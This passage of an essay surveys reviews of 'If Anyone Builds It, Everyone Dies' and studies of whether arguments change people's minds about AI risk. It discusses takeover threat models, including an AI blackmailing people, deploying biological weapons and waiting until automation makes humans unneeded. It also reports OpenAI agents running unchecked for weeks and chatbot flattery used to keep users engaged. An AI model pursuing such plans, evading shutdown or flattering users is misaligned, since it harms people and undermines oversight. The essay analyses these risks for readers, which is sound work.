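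That episode is the best evidence to emerge since most of the reviews appeared, but critics interpret it differently. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), quotes Melanie Mitchell, who had earlier criticised Russell's book. She says that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that OpenAI's staff could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention.

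Mitchell's explanation is plausible, and it is a reason not to describe the agents as beyond anyone's control. It is less reassuring about the future, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to make mistakes with systems they don't understand, and this company made several. The episode doesn't show what would have happened if the agents had been able to prevent a shutdown.

Another complaint is mistaken. Karpf says the authors can't define intelligence and wave the problem away, and the *New York Times* reviewer also said the book lacked a definition. But the book defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20, as Steven Adler pointed out in a correction that Mowshowitz quotes. Critics can still argue that the definitions are bad, which may be what Karpf meant.

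### Analogies and the range of possible minds

Several reviewers thought the book used analogies where it needed arguments. Some of these analogies are useful explanations. Huntington, for example, repeats a comparison with DNA that doctors will easily understand. Engineers can read the numbers inside an AI without knowing why it behaves as it does, just as scientists can read a person's genome without knowing why that person is a psychopath or a saint.

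The comparison also shows a gap in the argument, because people can predict how a system will generally behave without understanding its details. Nobody can read a child's future character in its genome, but paediatricians know that most children do not become psychopaths. However, that knowledge comes from very long experience with children, and people will have no such experience with the first superintelligence.

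*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bases its argument on the wide range of things a machine could want. The authors write that an AI with strange goals would no more happen to create a future full of thriving people than humans would happen to put a prime number of stones in every house. Collier objects that they treat this as obvious and seem to resent having to defend it, while Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious.

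The chance that a superintelligence would look after people depends on how strongly training favours good sets of goals, not only on how many possible sets are bad. Suppose only one possible set in a million is good. If training picked a set at random, the chance of a good result would be one in a million. If training made each good set a million times more likely than each bad one, the chance would be about one in two.

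Collier gives a reason to think it might favour them. The most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, and when chatbots have harmed users, the cause has often been easy to understand. Flattery, for example, keeps people talking and makes the product more profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, as Huntington quotes them, that a mature superintelligence's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it is trained. They may be right, but the analogy with stones doesn't show that they are.

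Hanson also doubts that training reveals nothing about what a mind will later want. Mowshowitz answers that the book never makes such a strong claim. That seems strictly correct, but Hanson is closer to the text than Mowshowitz allows, because the book does call those preferences "practically impossible to predict". The difference between the two claims matters little to a reader who wants to know whether good training could help.

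Hanson also questions the assumption that people must exert all their influence early. He thinks people might have a long period in which to watch how AIs behave and reward some behaviour more than others. Mowshowitz replies that once AI is sufficiently superhuman, human rewards would hardly matter. Both could be right about different periods, so how long AI takes to reach that point is crucial.

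### Certainty beyond the premises

Almost every reviewer who engaged with the argument thought the authors were too confident, including several who recommended the book. According to comments that Mowshowitz reports, the authors put the chance of surviving a superintelligence at roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent. Mowshowitz would like to add "probably" to the title.

Marcus reduces the book to three claims: superintelligence will come, it will inevitably try to eliminate humanity, and people can prevent this only by refusing to build it. He mostly accepts the first and rejects the other two. He objects to the second because existing AI systems have shown no malice, but the book's argument requires only that a superintelligence be indifferent to people. Huntington, a doctor writing for other doctors, explains this correctly.

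Marcus's case against the third claim is better. He thinks a superintelligence might win a war against humanity but wouldn't be certain to, because plans go wrong and people would fight back. He adds that the book's story is a series of improbable events: the AI decides to build biological weapons, it blackmails people, they all give in, and the authorities never notice.

A plan with five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of working, succeeds only about 17 per cent of the time. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the story tries several approaches at once and expects many of them to fail. If it had ten such plans that succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one working would be about 84 per cent.

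But a failed attack might alert people. If every failure had a 50 per cent chance of leading them to shut the AI down for good, its overall chance of success would be only about 29 per cent. Marcus and Mowshowitz therefore disagree mostly about how people would respond. Marcus expects them to unite once they know that a machine is attacking them, while Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would turn off the server farms at the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's runaway agents were active for weeks, which suggests that his doubt is reasonable, although a deadly attack would attract much more attention.

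Collier argues that the authors' certainty also requires AI to jump quickly from subhuman to superhuman ability. If progress is gradual, people can study each system before they build the next, and they get more than one attempt. She complains that the book gives this jump two sentences in its introduction and hardly defends it. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a jump. Mowshowitz agrees and notes that the AI in the book's own story doesn't improve explosively.

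Even some of Yudkowsky's sympathisers concede part of Collier's point. Jeffrey Ladish, who defends the book's conclusion, thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect AI to go almost instantly from village idiot to Einstein. Systems have spent years between those levels, and Ladish suggests that researchers could use them to help with alignment. This makes a survival rate of 1 or 2 per cent harder to justify, but it doesn't refute the book, because a few years may not be enough to solve alignment.

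The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also reviewed the book critically. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if companies race to build superintelligence, nobody can reasonably be more than 90 per cent confident that everything necessary will go right, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered, correctly, that the book does not argue for a 10 per cent chance. The reply is still a good argument for caution, but it defends a weaker claim than the one in the book's title.

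### Factories, chips and hands

Aaronson and Kaveh both doubted that an AI could overcome the practical obstacles to a quick takeover. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post gave the most detailed version of this objection. The commenter argued that a superintelligence would run on chips, which are some of the most complicated objects people have ever made. The chips would wear out, and replacing them would require pure silicon, extremely intricate machines, electricity, transport and the knowledge of tens of millions of workers, so an AI that killed those workers would also be killing itself. The commenter compared this to human minds running on anthills, in which case people would care much more about ants.

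Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this. According to Huntington, they believe automation is already so extensive that a superintelligence would be no more stuck in a computer than a person is stuck in a brain. That explains how an AI might act in the world, but not how it would keep a semiconductor factory running the week after everyone died.

An AI could avoid the problem by waiting. In *AI 2027*, the forecast that Kaveh was criticising, the AI first covers land with factories and solar panels, and releases its biological weapons only when it no longer needs people. In that case the bottlenecks would delay the catastrophe but not prevent it. The delay would matter a good deal because people might notice what was happening, but they would also be benefiting from the factories and might not want to stop.

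Becker's wider argument about physical limits is less relevant here. He may be right that nobody will ever turn galaxies into computers, but a machine wouldn't need to do that to make the Earth uninhabitable.

### Climate change and harms people can already see

Aron advises working on climate change instead, and Dihal had earlier made much the same objection to *Human Compatible*. Lawson and Huntington, however, worry about both. Lawson calls climate change an emergency that governments are scarcely addressing, and asks his readers to worry about AI as well.

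Aron could reply that time and money are limited, but he would then need to show that an extra hour or pound does more good spent on climate change than on AI risk. Climate change is much better understood, which supports his view, but many more people already work on it, which counts against his view. Certainty that AI won't cause extinction would settle the matter without any comparison with climate change.

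Ball is more concerned about the harm AI is already doing, and says that fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy need urgent legislation. He quotes the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks talk of extinction may create a convenient smokescreen for these harms, whether or not anyone intends it. Mowshowitz denies that the two concerns conflict. Whether they do depends on how people divide their attention, so a better argument about superintelligence or a longer list of present harms can't settle it.

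### Philip Ball and the alarm of autumn 2026

Ball trained in chemistry and physics and spent many years as an editor at *Nature*. A resignation prompted his October 2026 essay for *Prospect*, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, though it could be mistaken for a late reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hinton then told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable".

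Ball mentions *If Anyone Builds It* as one of several earlier warnings, along with *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's remarks. He argues that Coxon had said nothing new, so the size of the reaction needs explaining. He summarises the book as its authors' terrified view of superintelligence and does not examine its argument. The essay is therefore poor evidence of how a science writer judged the book, though it shows that Ball thought the book had not caused the sort of alarm that Coxon caused with a few posts.

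His main objection is that the AI industry gets to define the problem. He argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. This is a reasonable criticism of some interviews. In his September article, he was dismayed that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his number.

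AI companies didn't invent talk of extinction, though they may find it useful. Ball's list of earlier warnings includes a philosopher at Oxford, a physicist at Cambridge and the leaders of a non-profit that wants to shut down the industry's main project. Ball thinks that many people who make these claims genuinely believe them.

After the *Prospect* essay, Ball wrote about AI again in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (2026), ten days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He described the thinking behind AI as harshly as before, calling it a "fever dream" of technological utopia and religious rapture borrowed from science fiction.

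Pinker also wrote a long sceptical essay that month, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), criticising Scott Alexander and *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, and Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander puts the chance that AI will kill everyone between one in five and one in three. That is far below Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate for a world that builds superintelligence, so a critic could refute their near-certainty without refuting Alexander's position.

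### Were doctors easier to convince?

The doctors were more receptive than Marcus and Becker, but the contrast between clinical training and training in physics or cognitive science weakens when other reviewers with a background in physics are included. Clinical training might make people take the book more seriously because doctors often act on a small chance of something terrible, and they may be less inclined to demand a complete theory first.

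| Reviewer | Training | Verdict on the book | Earlier position on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawson | Medicine | Persuaded | Doesn't say |
| Huntington | Medicine, with a PhD | Accepts the warning | Doesn't say |
| Marcus | Cognitive science | Worried, but finds the book deeply flawed | Well-known critic of the AI industry |
| Becker | Astrophysics | Rejects the argument | Had written a book against similar ideas |
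| Hanson | Physics, then social science | Doubts several central claims | Had argued with Yudkowsky since 2008 |
| Nielsen | Physics | Recommends it, but sees significant holes | Already worried |
| Byrnes | Physics | Agrees with about 90 per cent | AI safety researcher |
| Ahuja | Space physics | Finds it plausible | Not known |

Both doctors were receptive to the book, while Marcus and Becker were both critical. If two receptive and two critical verdicts were assigned to these four people at random, both doctors would get receptive ones one time in six. Five of the eight people in the full table were broadly receptive, and chance alone would put both doctors among those five about 36 per cent of the time. These results don't justify a conclusion about medicine.

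The eight reviewers are not a random sample either. Lawson edits the journal whose site published his review, and both doctors work in the same branch of medicine. A search for reviews also misses people such as cardiologists and chemists who read the book, were unimpressed and wrote nothing. The review by Estep, a geneticist, is another reason not to assume that life scientists will be sympathetic.

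The reviewers' earlier opinions on AI predict their verdicts better than their training does. Marcus, Becker, Hanson, Nielsen and Byrnes had all taken public positions on AI before the book came out, and each reviewed it much as those positions would suggest. The two doctors had no such record to defend, so their reviews may be better evidence of how the book affects newcomers. Unfortunately, neither wrote down what he believed before reading it.

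## What surveys and experiments show about reading and changed minds

Many of the people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026 recorded their views beforehand, unlike the two family doctors. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience the same questions before and after the roughly hour-long event. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put objections to him for 35, and the audience then asked questions.

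The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

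Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Plausibly, an argument has more effect the first time someone hears it. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and an hour of unfamiliar arguments may have led some people to underrate what they had known before.

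The survey also shows how strong self-selection can be. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In other polls that used the same sentence, 70 per cent of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. AI had advanced a good deal by 2026, which may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an evening talk with this title are not typical. After the event, 96 per cent agreed, an increase of about two people. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73 to 85 per cent.

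There was no comparison group, so the changes could reflect Soares's manner or a feeling that politeness called for a higher answer. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the measured average shift overstates the change across the whole audience. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later to see whether the changes lasted.

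Some of these people were probably scientists outside AI. Eight were faculty or academic researchers, and 23 worked in scientific fields outside universities, but the survey had no question about which fields, so a few may have worked in AI. The 25 people from academia, including students and staff, did not differ significantly from the other 64, though with groups this small, only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

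### Short texts assigned at random

An experimenter can supply the missing comparison group by assigning readings at random. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) did this with AI experts. He emailed about 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Software gave each participant one of four short readings. Three were Russell's summary of his worries about alignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and an older warning by Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies. The fourth, the control, was a *WIRED* news article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

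Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing, but there was no clear sign that it changed more minds than the others.

Field thinks the result shows how firmly experts hold their views of AI, but the experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the software divided them evenly. With groups that small and answers that varied, a comparison of two groups' final ratings would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. That is a large difference to expect from less than five minutes' reading, though comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive.

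The same survey found that 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, which would be encouraging for anyone who writes popular books. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms. About one participant in eleven was an AI safety researcher, and that group alone could produce much of the correlation.

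AI experts are a poor substitute for outside scientists because they already have opinions about AI and careers in it. Members of the public have neither, though few of them are scientists. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll of Americans. In the main version, 500 people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, including a control, and then estimated it again. About 45 people read each argument. AI Impacts ran four versions of the poll, found the results "very confusing" and warned that it had not checked carefully for errors. The design is good, but the poll is too rough to establish how much an argument changes people's minds.

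### What AI researchers like to read

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), about 28 researchers who had published machine-learning papers rated eight short texts and talks on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which Field later used, came fifth. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that argued directly for existential risk from power-seeking AI came last.

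Many of the researchers disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. They wanted evidence, presented by people who worked on AI. If they judge books the same way, *The Alignment Problem* should suit them better than *Superintelligence*. But nobody in the study read either book, and biologists may have different tastes.

The ranking is uncertain. Steinhardt's posts scored 5.7 out of 7 for how much participants liked them, and a talk by Vael Gates, one of the two people running the study, scored 5.4. A reader calculated that if the two were equally popular, chance would produce a gap at least that large 29 per cent of the time. Everyone also had the same recommended reading order, so the earlier texts may have raised or lowered the scores of the later ones.

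Readers who commented on Gates and Burns's study raised a more serious problem, which is that a text can please people by avoiding anything they might dispute. Steinhardt's posts contain little about catastrophe, and one reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on as before. Another wanted to replace the question about agreement with "how much did this change your mind?" A third suggested showing people the same texts under different authors' names. Gates agreed that an author's standing probably mattered, but didn't expect to have the money or the access to researchers to test it. Gates's own talk is a partial exception to the effect of standing, because it ranked second although Gates is not an AI researcher.

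In a separate project, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would not do exactly what their designers intended and would have reasons to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

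These figures are much more impressive than Field's, perhaps because an interviewer, unlike a text, can answer the objection a person actually has. But the researchers were reporting their own changes to the person who had interviewed them, and a lasting effect on beliefs need not mean more worry. Gates also asked 58 of them whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation, and 24 (41 per cent) said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If the other 39 would all have said no, the figure for all 97 is 25 per cent.

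### Months of argument

An hour may be too short to change someone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave participants in a 2022 tournament four months to estimate the risks from nuclear weapons, disease and AI, with incentives to persuade one another. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the other 89 were experts.

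The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they would never face embarrassment for a wrong forecast about the distant future. This tournament is more relevant to scientists outside AI than the studies of AI researchers are, since its experts came from various fields related to existential risk. However, the superforecasters qualified through their predictions, regardless of occupation.

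A follow-up in April and May 2023 concentrated on AI. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about it and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, far longer than it takes to read any of the four books, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

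| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less concerned. Many participants did not credit the project's arguments for their changes.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88. But they expected the world to change more slowly after that than the concerned group did, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It* depend on such arguments, so they are poorly suited to persuading them. The sceptics said they would be moved more by demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut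 down. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again after OpenAI's trouble with its runaway agents.

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so its results may be a poor guide to how a botanist who has never thought about the subject would respond. They may be a better guide to scientists who have already taken a position. Such scientists seem to be stubborn about other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents on questions unrelated to AI whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. Scholars described a shift in about 34 per cent of the answers and no shift in 24 per cent. In the other 41 per cent or so, they said that it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though they often came away with a more nuanced view.

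### Whether the change lasts

None of the studies with before-and-after measurements followed participants for long. The best evidence about whole books is still Hormes and colleagues' study of *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, which asked psychology students about food and scored their agreement with the book's main themes from 0 to 10. In the autumn of 2007, first-years who had just received the book averaged 5.41, and their classmates averaged 4.30. A year later, the difference had almost vanished, with students from the year group that had received the book averaging 4.62 and everyone else 4.55.

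Two beliefs lasted better. A year later, students who had been sent the book were still more opposed to corn subsidies and more convinced that the quality of American food was declining. Hormes and colleagues point out that these ideas were probably new to the students and didn't require them to do anything, whereas buying organic food or giving up meat meant breaking a habit.

If they are right, a belief that AI is dangerous might last fairly well in scientists outside the field, who could hold it without changing any of their experiments. News about AI would also keep reminding them of the book. But the same news would reach colleagues who hadn't read it, and their concern might rise to match the readers'. A researcher who surveyed only the readers would see a lasting rise in concern and could easily credit the book with all of it.

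### What people remember

Asking people how they came to their views is much cheaper than following them for a year. The largest surveys of this kind cover effective altruism, the movement that drew Geoffrey Miller back to AI. Members report where they first heard of the movement, rather than what made them worry about AI.

Respondents named books much less often than personal contacts. In the 2020 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 9 per cent of the 1,912 people who answered the question named a book, article or blog post, and 16 per cent named a personal contact. The *EA Survey 2022* reported 13.1 and 22.6 per cent. The share who named a book must be smaller than the first figure in each survey, unless nobody named an article or blog post.

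For the 2019 survey, which had 2,137 answers, Rethink Priorities also counted the particular books, podcasts and talks that people mentioned in comments. Peter Singer's name came up most often, in 17.6 per cent of those comments. Singer is best known for writing about poverty and animals, so members who arrived through a book often arrived through one unrelated to AI. Some members are scientists, but all joined a movement that takes AI risk seriously, so the survey leaves out most readers who were unimpressed.

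Surveys of AI safety researchers have the same problem and are much smaller. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on conversations with eleven people in the field, and its author warns that they are not a random sample and that survivorship bias may matter. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, the organisers of another survey, which had 70 respondents, describe theirs as "basically, 'what converted you'" and offer to share the results privately. Even complete answers would cover only people who ended up in AI safety, though some of them may once have been physicists or biologists.

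Memory is a further difficulty. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* asked people on an online forum about their first exposure to the subject, and one reader gave up on the questionnaire. He had "no clue" when he first heard about AI safety, because he had picked it up gradually, and little idea what he had first thought of it.

Even someone with a perfect memory could give survey answers that are hard to interpret. A physicist might have heard about superintelligence on a podcast in 2015, read Bostrom in 2017 without much alarm, and become worried in 2023 after using ChatGPT. She would name the podcast if asked where she first met the idea, and probably ChatGPT if asked what convinced her. If asked whether a book influenced her, she might well say yes, because Bostrom helped her understand what she was seeing. All three answers would be true, but only the last would count as evidence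 of the book's influence. Pearl and Aaronson, who both said they had changed their minds, were also choosing what to mention.

### An experiment with a whole book

A better study would give scientists outside AI one of the books, choosing at random who gets it now and who gets it a year later. A limited search found no study of this kind for any of the four books, with scientists or anyone else.

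The researchers would ask scientists from a range of fields whether they considered catastrophic risk from AI a priority, first before anyone received a book and again a year later, just before the second group received its copies. Both groups would have volunteered to read the same book and lived through the same year of AI news, so any difference between them at the end, apart from chance, should come from the book, including any conversations it started. The result would apply only to scientists willing to join such a study, who may be more curious about AI than their colleagues.

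Suppose that 20 per cent of the scientists still waiting for the book call the risk a priority at the end of the year, compared with 30 per cent of those who received it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at the usual 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The middle bracket reflects how much answers vary from person to person. The last bracket is the difference. Because it is squared, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

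Many people who receive a book don't read it. Only 54 per cent of the first-year students in the study by Hormes and colleagues had read all or most of Pollan's book. If half the scientists given the AI book read it, and only they are persuaded, the difference between the two groups falls from 10 points to 5, and the experiment needs about 1,090 people in each group to detect it.

The researchers would have to compare everyone they sent a book to, including people who never opened it, with everyone who was still waiting for one. Leaving out the people who never opened the book would bring self-selection back in, because nobody could identify the equivalent people in the waiting group.

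Researchers would also have to persuade people who disliked the book to answer the final survey. Suppose the book changes nobody's mind, and 58 of the 290 people who received it, or 20 per cent, call AI risk a priority. If 40 of the other 232 are so irritated that they never reply, the figure among those who do is 58 out of 250, or 23 per cent, and the book would appear to have raised concern by three points.

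The wording of the question also needs care. Scientists' agreement with the sentence that 70 per cent of American voters accepted would probably start well above 20 per cent. Detecting a rise from 70 to 80 per cent would take the same 290 people per group, but scientists can agree that AI risk deserves attention alongside pandemics without giving any other risk less attention. Asking them to choose between AI and other risks would reveal more about their priorities.

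Recruitment would be the hardest part. At the 10 per cent response rate that Field estimated for his survey, recruiting 580 scientists would take about 5,800 invitations, and recruiting 2,180 would take nearly 22,000. The rate would probably be lower if scientists were asked to read a whole book and answer questions a year later, since Field was asking for a few minutes of reading.
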